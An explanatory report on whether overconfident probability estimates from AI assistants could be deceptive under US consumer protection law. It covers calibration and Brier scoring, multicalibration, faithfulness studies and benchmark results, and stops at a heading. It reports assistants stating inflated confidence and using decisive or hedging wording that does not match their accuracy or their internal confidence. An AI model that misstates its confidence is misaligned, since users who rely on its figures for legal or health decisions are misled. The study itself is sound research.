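# When an AI system's stated confidence becomes a deceptive claim under consumer protection law

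## The question and the law it falls under

Stated confidence is what an AI assistant says about how likely something is or how sure it is, either as a number ("85%") or in words ("very likely"). People ask assistants for such estimates about lawsuits, symptoms, job applications and business plans. The answers are often overconfident, meaning that the stated probability is higher than the share of cases in which the statement proves right. Consumer protection law governs whether a company deceives its users by offering an overconfident assistant. In the United States, the relevant law is chiefly Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act and the state laws modelled on it.

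Suppose a tenant whose landlord is withholding a deposit describes the lease and the condition of the flat to an AI assistant, which answers, "you have an 85% chance of getting your deposit back". The tenant turns down the landlord's offer of half the money and goes to small claims court. Another user describes a rash, reads that it is "90% likely to be harmless", and decides not to see a doctor. Suppose also that only 60% of tenants in this position recover their deposits, and that only 70% of such rashes are harmless. Unlike the claims that consumer protection lawyers usually handle, neither figure appeared in an advertisement, and nobody at the company wrote either figure or saw it before the user did.

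### How a model comes to state a probability

The language model behind an assistant produces text one small piece, or token, at a time. At each step it computes a weight for every token that could come next, and the software selects one and adds it to the text. The figure "85%" is produced in the same way as the words around it. The weight on the token "85" measures how well that token fits as the next piece of text, not the tenant's chances. Developers first train the model to predict human writing, in which lawyers, patients and people on forums state odds with varying care. They then train it further on ratings of its answers by people or other models, or on rewards for answers that a program can check. This later training does not directly push stated odds toward the true rate unless some of the scores depend on whether those odds match outcomes. If an assistant searches the web or runs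 a calculation before it answers, the number may be based on a real statistic, but the sentence on the user's screen can look the same either way.

### Section 5 and the three elements of deception

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices in or affecting commerce", but the Act does not define "deceptive". The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the Act, gave a working definition in its Policy Statement on Deception (FTC, 1983), a letter to the chairman of a House committee that drew general principles from the agency's earlier cases. Under this definition, a representation, omission or practice is deceptive if it (1) is likely to mislead (2) a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances and (3) is material. Federal courts use the same three elements, as Jindia, Benavidez and Wood (2026) note in *Comments of Free Press*,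 citing *FTC v. Moses*, a 2019 appeals court ruling.

A representation is anything a company conveys to consumers, expressly or by implication. The 85% figure the tenant received is an express claim about his chances and arguably an implied claim that the company has some basis for the number. An omission counts when the company leaves out a qualification needed to keep the rest from misleading.

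The requirement of reasonableness protects companies from liability for eccentric readings. In the FTC's usual example, from a 1963 decision, a baker is not liable for a customer's belief that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. But a reading can be reasonable even if most consumers do not share it, and a practice that misleads a significant minority of reasonable consumers is deceptive. If a claim has two reasonable meanings and one is false, the seller is liable for the false one. The Commission judges a claim by its net impression, meaning what a reasonable consumer takes from the communication as a whole. When a company targets a particular group, such as the seriously ill, the Commission asks how a reasonable member of that group would respond.

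A claim is material if it is likely to affect a consumer's choice of a product or conduct regarding it. The FTC presumes that express claims and claims that significantly involve health or safety are material, but a company may rebut this presumption with evidence.

The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone. Sayyed (2026), in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement*, treats it as well settled that motive is irrelevant, citing a 2005 appeals court decision among others. Because the test is whether a practice is likely to mislead, the agency also does not have to produce a consumer who was misled. Fair (2019), in an outline of FTC law, adds that it need not prove actual injury. The 1983 statement reaches the same conclusion by treating injury and materiality as the same thing. If consumers would probably have chosen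 differently without the deception, injury is likely, and likely injury is enough. On this view, the case about the rash does not depend on whether the rash turned out to be dangerous.

### Who can sue, and for what

Only the FTC can enforce Section 5 itself. According to the FTC (2025), it can bring a complaint before an administrative law judge or go directly to a federal court. In an administrative case, a company may settle by consent without admitting liability. A company that contests the complaint and loses before the judge can appeal to the full Commission and then to a federal court of appeals. If it loses, it is ordered to cease and desist, and each later violation of that order exposes it to a civil penalty. In federal court, the agency can ask for a preliminary or permanent injunction. An order against the company in the two examples might forbid its assistant to state odds on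 legal disputes or symptoms without supporting evidence, or might require a clear disclosure next to the number.

Money is harder for the FTC to obtain. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) the Supreme Court held that the agency's power to seek injunctions does not extend to monetary awards. The FTC can seek redress for consumers after a cease-and-desist order, but it must show that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was "dishonest or fraudulent". It can also seek penalties from a company that was not a party to an earlier litigated order, if that company had actual knowledge that the practice was unlawful. So the company's state of mind, which has no bearing on whether it broke the law, becomes relevant when the agency seeks money. What the company had learned from its own tests about the assistant's overconfidence would then matter a good deal.

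The tenant cannot sue under Section 5, which gives private persons no right to sue, but he may be able to sue under a state consumer protection act. State attorneys general enforce these acts, and many of the acts also let consumers sue. Many direct courts to look to the FTC's reading of Section 5, so the same three elements often apply even where the wording differs. The rule that nobody has to prove injury often does not apply in private suits, where the plaintiff commonly has to show a loss of his own. The tenant who refused half his deposit and then lost could at least try to show one.

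The FTC might hesitate to take up such a case, because it looks closely before acting against a product that is inexpensive, often bought and easy to evaluate. Sellers of such products want repeat customers and have little to gain from misleading anyone. Sayyed argues that many general-purpose AI services fit this description because people use them often and outsiders benchmark them quickly, though he grants that users can judge some outputs more easily than others. A probability must be among the hardest outputs to judge. A tenant who loses after being told he had an 85% chance of winning cannot tell whether the estimate was wrong or he was among the unlucky 15%.

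### The argument for liability

The case that overconfident answers violate Section 5 has four premises:

1. The assistant's answer is a representation by the company that offers the assistant.
2. A stated probability can be false, or can lack the basis that it implies.
3. Such a probability is likely to mislead users who are acting reasonably.
4. It is material, in that it is likely to affect what those users choose or do.

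If all four hold for the same body of answers, those answers meet every element of the 1983 test. One disappointed tenant doesn't show that an 85% estimate was wrong. An enforcer would have to show that the assistant was poorly calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities didn't match outcomes. That would require many cases in which the assistant said 85%, and the share that came out as predicted. The statute's word "practice" fits a charge about many answers better than one about a single sentence.

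A company can contest each premise separately. First, it can say that the model wrote the sentence in reply to the user's prompt and no employee approved it, so the company's only representations are those in its advertising and terms of service. If that is right, the model's stated confidence is not the company's claim, and an enforcer must rely on the marketing instead. Second, the company can say that 85% is an opinion about an uncertain matter, which no single outcome can refute. But the FTC will act on a claim phrased as an opinion if the speaker misrepresents the basis for it or the listener reasonably takes it as a statement of fact. Third, the company can say that everyone knows chatbots make mistakes. A user may know this and still take the 85% at face value, because a general awareness of error does not tell them that the stated confidence is too high, or by how much.

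Materiality is probably the easiest premise to establish for the rash, since a claim about health is presumptively material. It is harder to establish for the tenant. His 85% is an express claim, which is also presumptively material, but the FTC's reason for that presumption, taken from a Supreme Court opinion on advertising, is that a business that chooses to promote something presumably believes consumers care about it. No one at the company chose to promote the tenant's odds. The definition also poses a difficulty, because a material claim affects conduct "regarding a product", and the product here is the assistant, while the tenant's decision concerned a lawsuit. One passage in the 1983 statement quotes an earlier decision that limits materiality to the decision to purchase.

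A user who acts on an assistant's estimate is using the product, because relying on estimates is what an assistant is for. The FTC offers some support for this view. It notes that material information may affect conduct other than a purchase, and its example is a complaint against Volkswagen of America over inaccurate instructions for fitting an oil filter, which affected how customers would use something they already owned. It also cites the American Law Institute's definition of a material fact as one that a reasonable person would regard as important in deciding how to act. The tenant's odds easily meet that definition. But the Volkswagen instructions concerned work on the car itself, and a court would have to make a deliberate choice to extend the same reasoning to a decision about a lawsuit.

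The main objection to the argument is that technical error is not deception. On this view, if a model's stated confidence is 85% when 60% is right, that is a mistake, like a weather service's forecast of sun on a day when it rains, and the remedy is a better forecasting method. The objection has some official backing. In a footnote to a policy statement on AI accuracy proposed in July, the FTC (2026) distinguishes between hallucinations, which are false statements that a model produces as if they were fact, and outputs that a company has deliberately steered. Sayyed, who criticises much of the proposal, wants the agency to keep and expand that distinction. Jindia and colleagues, writing for the advocacy group Free Press, list the distinction among the proposal's departures from past practice.

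The objection fails as a point about blame, because deception under Section 5 does not require blame. Sayyed himself gives the reason when discussing state law: "Deception liability attaches to the mismatch between representations and reality", he writes, and not to the design choice underneath. If so, it should not matter whether the mismatch came from a design choice or from the limits of the technology. The objection is stronger as a point about expectations. If reasonable users already expect an assistant's odds to be rough, a rough figure does not mislead them, and the dispute becomes one about what users in fact believe. The objection is also weaker against an error that the company has measured and could have corrected than against one that nobody knows how to remove.

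### What regulators and courts have decided

As of early December 2026, no regulator or court appears to have decided a case specifically about a model's miscalibrated confidence. The argument above is therefore untested, and the closest decisions each address only part of it.

The FTC's earlier AI cases concerned companies' marketing claims about their products. DoNotPay advertised its chatbot as a substitute for a human lawyer, IntelliVision made claims about the accuracy of its facial recognition software, and Evolv said its scanners could detect weapons. In each case a person at the company had decided to make the claim, so the FTC did not have to determine whether an AI-generated answer counts as the company's own claim.

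Courts abroad have begun to answer that question for chatbots on companies' own websites. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) describes a ruling by the Higher Regional Court of Hamm, in Germany, against a cosmetic treatment company whose chatbot had falsely told consumers that its two doctors were specialists in aesthetic medicine. The court held the doctors, who manage the company, responsible and rejected the defence that the chatbot was a third party. It prohibited the claims but allowed an appeal. A 2024 Canadian decision had rejected a similar defence. DLA Piper knew of no comparable US decision as of mid-June 2026. The Hamm case also concerned a false statement about the company's own staff, which is much easier to judge than a probability about a consumer's rash.

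The closest regulatory outcome comes from Italy, where the competition and consumer authority, the AGCM, examined whether the AI companies DeepSeek, Mistral and NOVA AI had adequately warned users about hallucinations. According to The Next Web's *Italy’s antitrust authority closes probes into DeepSeek, Mistral, and Nova AI*, the authority was concerned that without such warnings users could not make an informed decision about whether to use the services, particularly for health, finance and law. It closed the cases after the companies made commitments, without finding an infringement or imposing a fine. The AGCM (2026) reported that permanent disclaimers in Italian now appear below the chat windows, and that DeepSeek agreed to invest in reducing hallucinations while recognising that current technology cannot prevent them entirely. The authority did not rule on any stated probability, and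 a warning that answers may be false does not address how high such a probability is.

Several state lawsuits in the United States against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, raise related issues, though their claims are so far only allegations. Florida sued in June 2026, alleging among other things that the company had misrepresented the safety and reliability of its products (ConsumerAffairs, 2026). In October, at least eight more states filed separate suits under their consumer protection laws. Iowa's suit alleges that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, according to WGAU's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026). California sued in November, accusing the company of deceptive safety claims, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). Iowa's allegation about medical advice is closest to the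 case of the user with the rash, because it concerns what the assistant tells people and not only what the company says about the assistant.

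## What it means for a stated probability to be right

The second premise of the argument for liability is that a stated probability can be false. Testing whether one is false requires more than one tenant's case, because an 85% chance of winning is compatible with both a win and a loss. Weather forecasters faced this problem long before AI assistants existed, and researchers have adapted some of the forecasters' tests to language models.

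### One tenant and 1,000 tenants

If 85% is right, a tenant will lose about as often as a die lands on six. A single case can disprove only a stated probability of 0% or 100%, and a handful of cases adds little evidence about the others. If 85% were right for each of ten tenants, there would still be about a one in 20 chance that six or fewer of them recovered their deposits.

Suppose instead that the assistant says 85% to 1,000 tenants in similar disputes, and 620 of them recover their deposits. If 85% were right, about 850 recoveries would be expected. The standard deviation, which measures how far the count typically strays from its average by chance, is √(1,000 × 0.85 × 0.15), or about 11. The actual count is 230 short, or about 20 standard deviations. Chance cannot plausibly explain that gap, so 85% was wrong for this group. This calculation assumes that the cases are independent. If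 one unsympathetic judge heard half of them, the count could vary far more, and an enforcer would need cases from more courts.

Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, argues that the reason for having probabilities is to predict counts of this kind. A single event either happens or doesn't, so the difference between a prediction of 0.6 and one of 0.9 shows up only over many events. Out of 100 events, about 60 should happen if each was given 0.6, and about 90 if each was given 0.9. Höltgen defines a set of predictions as calibrated if they add up to the number of events that occur. The assistant's 1,000 predictions of 0.85 add up to 850, but only 620 recoveries occurred. Even perfectly calibrated predictions would give only the number of tenants who will win, without identifying them.

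Researchers who test language models usually want stated confidence to match outcomes at each level, not only in total, so that 85% of the things an assistant calls 85% likely turn out true, and 40% of the things it calls 40% likely. Suppose the assistant also says 40% to a second 1,000 tenants, and 630 of them recover their deposits. Its predictions for all 2,000 tenants add up to 1,250 recoveries, which matches the actual total. But both figures are wrong by 23 percentage points, with 85% too high and 40% too low.

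### Expected calibration error

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, taken over groups of answers with similar confidence. To calculate it, a tester sorts the answers into bins, such as 0–10%, 10–20% and so on. For each bin k, the tester finds the average stated confidence q̄ₖ and the share of answers that proved right, ȳₖ. The size of the gap between them then counts in proportion to the number of answers in the bin, nₖ, out of the total n:

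ECE = Σₖ (nₖ / n) × |q̄ₖ − ȳₖ|

For the 2,000 tenants, this gives ½ × |0.85 − 0.62| + ½ × |0.40 − 0.63| = 0.23.

The formula ignores the direction of each error, so an ECE of 0.23 could come from an assistant that is too confident, too cautious, or both at different times. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a test of 15 models, therefore also reports a signed gap, which is the average of stated confidence minus outcome and is positive when a model is overconfident. The signed gap for the 2,000 tenants is zero because the two errors cancel. An enforcer who alleges overconfidence would want the signed gap for the high confidence figures alone.

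ECE also depends on the choice of bins, as ffrench-Constant and colleagues acknowledge about their own ten bins of equal width. If a tester put all 2,000 tenants into one bin, the average stated confidence and the recovery rate would both be 62.5%, and the ECE would fall from 0.23 to zero without a change in any answer. A company and an enforcer could therefore report quite different errors from the same records.

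### The Brier score

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability qᵢ and the outcome yᵢ, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

B = (1/n) Σᵢ (qᵢ − yᵢ)²

A perfect forecaster scores 0, the worst forecaster scores 1, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25. Among the first 1,000 tenants, each of the 620 winners adds (0.85 − 1)² = 0.0225 to the sum, and each of the 380 losers adds (0.85 − 0)² = 0.7225. The score is the average, 0.62 × 0.0225 + 0.38 × 0.7225 = 0.2885. If the assistant had told everyone 62%, it would have scored 0.62 × 0.1444 + 0.38 × 0.3844 = 0.2356. The 85% figure scored worse than saying 50% to everyone would have, even though most of the tenants got their money back.

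The Brier score comes from *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950), a paper from the US Weather Bureau. Brier worried that forecasters would announce something other than what they expected in order to earn a better score. He wanted a score that gave them no reason to do so, and wrote that a forecaster who tried to beat it with unjustified certainties would be "fooling nobody but himself". His original formula adds the errors for rain and for no rain, so its values are twice those of the modern formula.

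Statisticians now call a score with this property a proper scoring rule. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) defines a rule as proper if a forecaster cannot lower the expected penalty by stating a probability other than the one they believe, and as strictly proper if doing so always raises it.

A few lines of algebra show that the Brier score is strictly proper. Let p be the true probability of the event and q the stated one. With probability p the event happens and the penalty is (1 − q)². With probability 1 − p it does not happen and the penalty is q². The expected score is therefore

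p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p − 2pq + q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first term, p(1 − p), depends only on the event, so the forecast can't change it. The second term, (q − p)², is zero when the stated probability equals the true one and positive otherwise, so stating the true probability always gives the best expected score. In the tenant example, with p = 0.62, the first term is 0.2356 and the second is 0.23² = 0.0529, for an expected score of 0.2885.

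Other scores that look just as sensible lack this property. Suppose the penalty were the absolute difference between the stated probability and the outcome, rather than its square. If the true probability is 62%, a forecaster who says 62% has an expected penalty of about 0.47, while one who says 100% has an expected penalty of only 0.38. Under that score, a forecaster does best by claiming certainty about anything more likely than not. The choice of score matters to developers as well as testers, because developers can use a score as a reward in training.

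The logarithmic score, like the Brier score, is a strictly proper rule. It is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, so a forecaster who says 100% and is wrong receives an infinite penalty. Under the Brier score, the penalty for the same mistake is 1. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that different proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently, even with unlimited data. A company's claim that its assistant states odds better than a rival's may therefore be true under one rule and false under another.

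A poor Brier score is not in itself evidence of a false probability. A model that guesses at random among four options and says "25%" each time is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875, the baseline in *Confidence Bench*. An assistant that correctly says 62% to every tenant is also perfectly calibrated but scores 0.2356, because the tenants' cases are closer to even. Statisticians therefore split proper scores into calibration loss, which comes from stated probabilities that do not match observed frequencies, and refinement loss, which would remain even if they did match. *Classifier Calibration* (2021), a survey, traces this split to work on the Brier score in 1963. For the tenants who heard 85%, the refinement loss is 0.2356 and the calibration loss is 0.0529, and only the calibration loss is evidence against the stated 85%.

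### Calibrated but uninformative

An assistant that gives every tenant the overall recovery rate of 62% has no calibration loss. But it gives the same answer to a tenant with dated photographs and a signed inventory as to one who left holes in the walls, so neither learns anything about his own case from a figure that is accurate for tenants in general.

Brier also saw that a good match between forecasts and frequencies "is not sufficient to indicate how useful the forecasts are". In his example, it rained on 3 of 10 occasions. A forecaster who said 30% every time would have been perfectly calibrated and would have scored 0.42 on his doubled scale, where lower is better. The actual forecasts varied by occasion and scored 0.19.

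The 62% figure for the 1,000 tenants can have the same problem. Suppose half of them live in a state where the landlord must prove any damage, and 450 of these 500 recover their deposits. The other half live in a state where the tenant must prove there was none, and only 170 recover theirs. That figure is right for the whole group, but 28 percentage points too low in the first state and 28 too high in the second. An assistant that gave 90% in the first state and 34% in the second would be just as well calibrated overall and would have a better Brier score, 0.1572 instead of 0.2356. It would tell a tenant in the second state that he would probably lose, while the assistant that gave everyone 62% would tell him that he would probably win.

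### Which group a tenant belongs to

*Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues, 2024) reports errors of this kind in Mistral-7B, a small open language model. The researchers asked the model for the birth dates of about 5,000 people and scored its confidence in each answer by how consistently it repeated that answer. Over the whole set, the scores were close to the share of correct answers. When the researchers split the set by nationality, the match was satisfactory for American and French people but very poor for almost all Indian and Chinese people.

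Errors can also cancel within a single subject. Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, studied software that predicts whether a model's answer is correct. Among computer security answers to which the software assigned 70–80% confidence, the average confidence was 76% and 75% were right, which looks like excellent calibration. But only 50% were right when the model's written reasoning included several plausible answers, and 91% were right when it didn't. In both studies, the researchers computed the confidence scores and no assistant stated them to users, but errors in stated figures can cancel in the same way.

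One response, called multicalibration, is to require calibration within each group on a list, such as each state, illness and age band. The groups may overlap. Detommaso and colleagues (2024) argue for this approach in *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* because a model's performance varies so much between tasks. They note that a model with ordinary calibration could still be overconfident about academic citations and underconfident about state capitals.

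Every person belongs to many groups with different frequencies, and often no group is clearly the right one to use. This is known as the reference class problem. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) illustrates it with a case from the philosophical literature. Of 1,000 people at a rodeo, only 10 paid to get in. One of the 1,000 is Alfred, a Canadian and former Boy Scout. The chance that he didn't pay is 99% based on the whole crowd, 10% based on the Boy Scouts there, and 33% based on the Canadians. He is the only Canadian Boy Scout there, so there are no data on anyone else with both traits. The tenant's case is similar because tenants in his state, tenants of his landlord and tenants with signed inventories may all have different recovery rates.

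The probability assigned to an event can depend on which group of similar cases it is compared with. Hájek, in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that this problem arises whether probabilities are understood as degrees of belief or as frequencies. Adding more detail does not obviously solve it. Dawid (2014), in *On Individual Risk*, considers the risk that a man called Sam will die within the next 12 months. The death rate among men of Sam's age and smoking habits is useful to an insurer, but each further detail shrinks the group, until it contains only Sam. Dawid sees little evidence that the rate would settle at one value along the way.

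His solution is to compare forecasts with what happened and to leave open whether "true probabilities" exist. The Brier score allows this because, when everyone in a group hears the same figure, the formula above holds exactly if p is the share of the group for whom the event occurred. An enforcer can therefore say that 85% was 23 points too high for these 1,000 tenants without taking a view on each tenant's real chance.

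The enforcer should not claim more than that. If it alleged that one tenant's true chance was 60%, the company could point to another group that includes him and in which 85% of tenants win. But the company cannot use this reply for all 1,000 tenants at once. Roth and Tolbert explain why by considering two models that disagree about many people. Suppose the assistant says 85% and a table of court statistics says 60% for the same large group. The share of the group that wins must differ from at least one of these figures by more than 12 points, so the outcomes will count heavily against that figure.

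Testing calibration within groups works only when the groups are large enough to measure, and it can be abused. If an enforcer tests 100 groups and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm in each, about five will seem to fail even when the assistant is perfectly calibrated. A company can report only broad groups in which the errors cancel out. Both problems are smaller if the parties choose the groups before anyone looks at the outcomes.

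### Faithfulness and accuracy

Calibration compares stated confidence with outcomes. Faithfulness compares it with the confidence that researchers can measure inside the model or in its repeated answers. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, score each step of a model's reasoning as

F = 1 − |D − C|

where D is the confidence that the wording conveys and C is the measured internal confidence, both between 0 and 1. Full agreement gives a score of 1. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) takes 0.5 as the baseline for a model whose stated confidence is unrelated to its internal confidence. A model that always claims certainty would score 0.5, for example, if its internal confidence were spread evenly from 0 to 1.

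This formula doesn't include whether answers are correct, so a model can be faithful without being calibrated. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions about legal deadlines and tells users it is 90% sure of each answer. When a researcher repeats any of these questions ten times, the model gives the same answer nine times, so its faithfulness is perfect. But only 600 of the 1,000 answers are right, because the model learned some common mistakes from its training text and repeats them consistently. Users who believe the 90% overestimate the model's accuracy by 30 percentage points.

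If the developer then trains the model to say "60%" to these questions and its answers stay as repetitive as before, the stated figure matches the outcomes. The model is now calibrated, but its faithfulness has dropped to 0.7. Anyone relying on the number is better off with this version. But faithfulness can help users when the internal confidence is informative. For example, a model might say "70%" every time, although its internal confidence is 95% for half of its answers and 45% for the other half, and both figures match outcomes. The 70% is calibrated, but users cannot tell which answers to check.

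A model's internal confidence depends on how it is measured. Gani and colleagues estimate it mainly from the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text, from the probabilities it assigns to possible next tokens, or from how often fresh attempts at a step agree with the original. The three methods gave substantially different estimates for the same pieces of reasoning. On one set of expert questions, average internal confidence for the model QwQ-32B was 82%, 61% or 70%, depending on the method, and the model answered 11% of the questions correctly. Anyone who says that a model "knew" its answer was doubtful therefore needs to specify which measure they mean.

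Accuracy is the share of answers that are right, regardless of the model's stated confidence. A model that guesses among four options with a stated confidence of 25% is calibrated, though most of its answers are wrong. If a model is right 90% of the time but its stated confidence is always 60%, it is accurate but badly calibrated. In *Confidence Bench*, the most accurate model was not the best calibrated.

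In the tenant example, measuring accuracy does not reveal the overconfidence. Suppose a tester treats any figure above 50% as a prediction that the tenant will win. An assistant that gives every tenant an 85% chance and one that gives every tenant a 62% chance are both right in 620 cases out of 1,000. A company that cited its assistant's accuracy would therefore not address a complaint about the 85% figure.

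### Confidence in an answer and the chance of an event

"I am 90% sure that the deadline is 14 March" and "you have a 90% chance of winning" contain the same number, but they are different kinds of claim. In the first, the 90% is about whether the assistant's answer is correct. *ConfTuner* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025), which presents a method for training models to state their confidence, defines the target as the probability that the model answers the question correctly. Before releasing a product, a company can test such claims by collecting deadlines that its assistant gave with 90% confidence, looking up the correct dates and counting how many match.

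The 90% in the second claim is about an event in the world. To test it, someone would have to find people who received that figure, wait for their cases to end and count the wins. Companies seldom learn how their users' lawsuits turned out, and the users who report back may not be typical. Some tenants will settle or give up. The estimate can also affect the result, since a tenant who hears 85% may refuse an offer he would otherwise have accepted. A practical substitute is to give the assistant the facts of old cases, without the rulings, and compare its figures with what the courts decided. This works only if the rulings were not in the model's training data.

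The two kinds of claim differ in what the tester counts as a success. For the deadline, a success is a correct answer from the assistant. For the rash, it is a harmless rash, and for the lawsuit, a win. The difference does not depend on whether the event is in the future. As Höltgen notes, a predicted event may already have happened, as long as the outcome is not available to whoever makes the prediction. The rash that an assistant calls "90% likely to be harmless" is already either harmless or dangerous, and a doctor might find out which the same day.

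When an assistant says "you will win, and I am 90% sure of it", the 90% is both its confidence in its answer and its estimate of the user's chance of winning. The difference between the two is clearest at low figures. An assistant that says "you have a 10% chance of winning" is estimating the user's chance, not expressing doubt about its answer. If it says this to 1,000 people and 100 of them win, the figure is calibrated. A tester who read the 10% as low confidence in the answer would reach the opposite conclusion.

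*Confidence Bench* measures a model's confidence in its answers by prompting it for the probability "that your answer is correct". Its multiple-choice questions cover topics such as arithmetic and the wording of well-known books. ffrench-Constant and colleagues caution that the stated figures may partly reflect the prompt's wording. A good result on such a test would be weak evidence for the tenant's 85%, because a model that gives accurate probabilities that it has recalled a fact correctly might still give inaccurate ones for how a court will rule.

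## How closely AI assistants' stated confidence matches their accuracy

Language models have tended to overstate their confidence since researchers began asking for it. In 2023 Xiong and colleagues tried a range of prompts for getting models to state their confidence as a number. According to a summary by ffrench-Constant and colleagues, the numbers were often too high, though more capable models tended to be better calibrated. Test results from 2025 and 2026 broadly support both findings. They also show large differences between products, including products from the same company, so an enforcer could not prove that a particular assistant is overconfident by citing research on assistants in general.

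### Confidence on request

The July 2026 benchmark by ffrench-Constant and colleagues has 200 multiple-choice questions, which the first author wrote by hand and the team keeps private so that they don't end up in training data. Fifty involve picturing physical events, such as what happens to a marble when someone puts it in a mug with a hole in the bottom and turns the mug over. Another fifty are calculations in which one slip leads to a plausible wrong option. Fifty more ask for a particular word in a well-known book. The last fifty ask about facts that nobody could work out without having been there, such as the colour of a kiosk on a certain Madrid street corner on a certain day.

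The prompt asks for one of four options and a whole number from 0 to 100, and explains that 50 means a coin flip and 25 a random guess. Each of the 15 models answered the full set three times. One human volunteer answered it once, with internet access and a minute for each question. These are the averages for nine of the models and the volunteer:

| | Brier score | Accuracy | Expected calibration error |
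|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.103 | 76.0% | 0.069 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.103 | 82.7% | 0.086 |
| Human volunteer | 0.105 | 70.5% | 0.053 |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning | 0.117 | 76.6% | 0.067 |
| GPT-5, low reasoning | 0.141 | 74.9% | 0.078 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.149 | 74.5% | 0.141 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.191 | 67.3% | 0.124 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.213 | 69.4% | 0.198 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.251 | 57.8% | 0.169 |
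| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.367 | 55.3% | 0.344 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the most accurate model, but ffrench-Constant and colleagues name Claude Opus 4.6 as the best calibrated. The two models' Brier scores hardly support this, since they are equal to three decimal places and each varied by more than that from run to run. Better evidence comes from a smoothed, bin-free form of expected calibration error, which was 0.059 for Claude and 0.115 for Gemini. Gemini could match Claude's Brier score despite its larger calibration error because the Brier score also improves with accuracy.

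Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, successive versions of one company's model, were right about equally often (74.5% and 76.0% of the time), but the older version's calibration error was twice as large. A buyer who compared only their accuracy would have missed this difference.

Five of the 15 models had worse Brier scores than 0.1875, the score of someone who guesses at random and says "25%" each time. Such a guesser scores fairly well because stating low confidence keeps the penalty for each wrong answer small. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the five, scored 0.191. If it had stated its average accuracy of 67.3% for every answer, it would have been perfectly calibrated overall but would have had a worse score of 0.220, so its confidence figures did help to separate right answers from wrong ones.

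By the same calculation, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite would have scored 0.247 by saying "55%" every time, but it scored a worse 0.367. Nearly all its confidence figures were either close to 25% or between 80% and 100%, and they bore little relation to whether the answer was right. A user would have done better to ignore them and assume every answer had a 55% chance of being right. Flash-Lite was one of Google's most recent models in the test, but it did worse than the older Gemini 2.5 models. A company that offers several models therefore can't defend all of them with results from the best one.

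Claude Opus 4.6, however, was underconfident in all four categories. On the questions about unknowable facts, the stronger models tended to state 25% confidence but guessed right considerably more often. An underconfident assistant would tell the tenant that his chances were worse than they were. That could also cost him money, but this argument for liability concerns overconfidence.

An opposing expert would point out the benchmark's limits. Its human baseline is a single person. ffrench-Constant and colleagues scored each refusal as a random guess at 25% confidence, so a model that declined to quote a copyrighted book scored about as well on that question as a well-calibrated guesser. Refusals made up 19% of responses from GPT-5 Nano, a small model. The tested models are also older than GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 and the other leading models of December 2026.

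### Confidence in the wording

A model also conveys confidence through its wording, such as "clearly" or "it may be". In their June 2026 study of faithfulness, Gani and colleagues measured this in reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer. The study covered seven publicly downloadable models and five sets of questions. A separate model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rated how decisive each step of the working sounded, from 0 to 1. On short texts, its ratings correlated at 0.88 with those of human readers.

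The models' wording was about as decisive on hard questions as on easier ones. DeepSeek-R1-8B, a small model, answered 76% of questions correctly on LegalBench, a set of legal reasoning problems, and 6% on a very hard set of expert questions, but its average decisiveness was 0.67 on the first and 0.68 on the second. For the larger QwQ-32B, accuracy fell from 82% to 11%, while decisiveness fell only from 0.62 to 0.55. The tone of the reasoning would have given readers almost no warning that the answers to the expert questions were nearly all wrong. These ratings cover only the reasoning steps, and a final answer may sound more or less certain.

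Both models got moderate faithfulness scores, averaging between 0.66 and 0.78 out of 1 depending on how internal confidence was estimated. These scores can overstate how closely a model's wording follows changes in its internal confidence. Because internal confidence often stayed within a narrow range, a model would score well if its wording always expressed confidence near the middle of that range.

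A more informative test is whether the wording becomes more decisive as internal confidence rises. When Gani and colleagues estimated internal confidence from the probabilities of possible next tokens, its rank correlation with decisiveness across whole answers was 0.63. When they estimated it from how often fresh attempts at a step agreed with the original, the correlation was only 0.10. Decisiveness was therefore much more closely related to how predictable the text was than to whether the model would reason the same way again.

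Cautious wording can be as misleading as confident wording. One study compared an ordinary version of Llama-3.1-8B with a version that others had trained on two million examples of long reasoning. On graduate-level science questions, the reasoning version hesitated and questioned itself more, and its decisiveness score was 0.46, compared with 0.80 for the ordinary version. The hedges in its reasoning did not reflect greater internal doubt, because its internal confidence, measured from its hidden states, was slightly higher than the ordinary version's (0.89 versus 0.84). Its faithfulness score was lower (0.53 versus 0.82).

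Instructions did not fix the problem either. Gani and colleagues tried prompts that asked for faithful expressions of uncertainty, including one that told the model it had good insight into its own confidence. Accuracy improved, but average faithfulness hardly changed. If a company responded to a complaint by adding "be honest about your uncertainty" to its assistant's hidden instructions, it would need to test whether the change had any effect.

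### How often models guess

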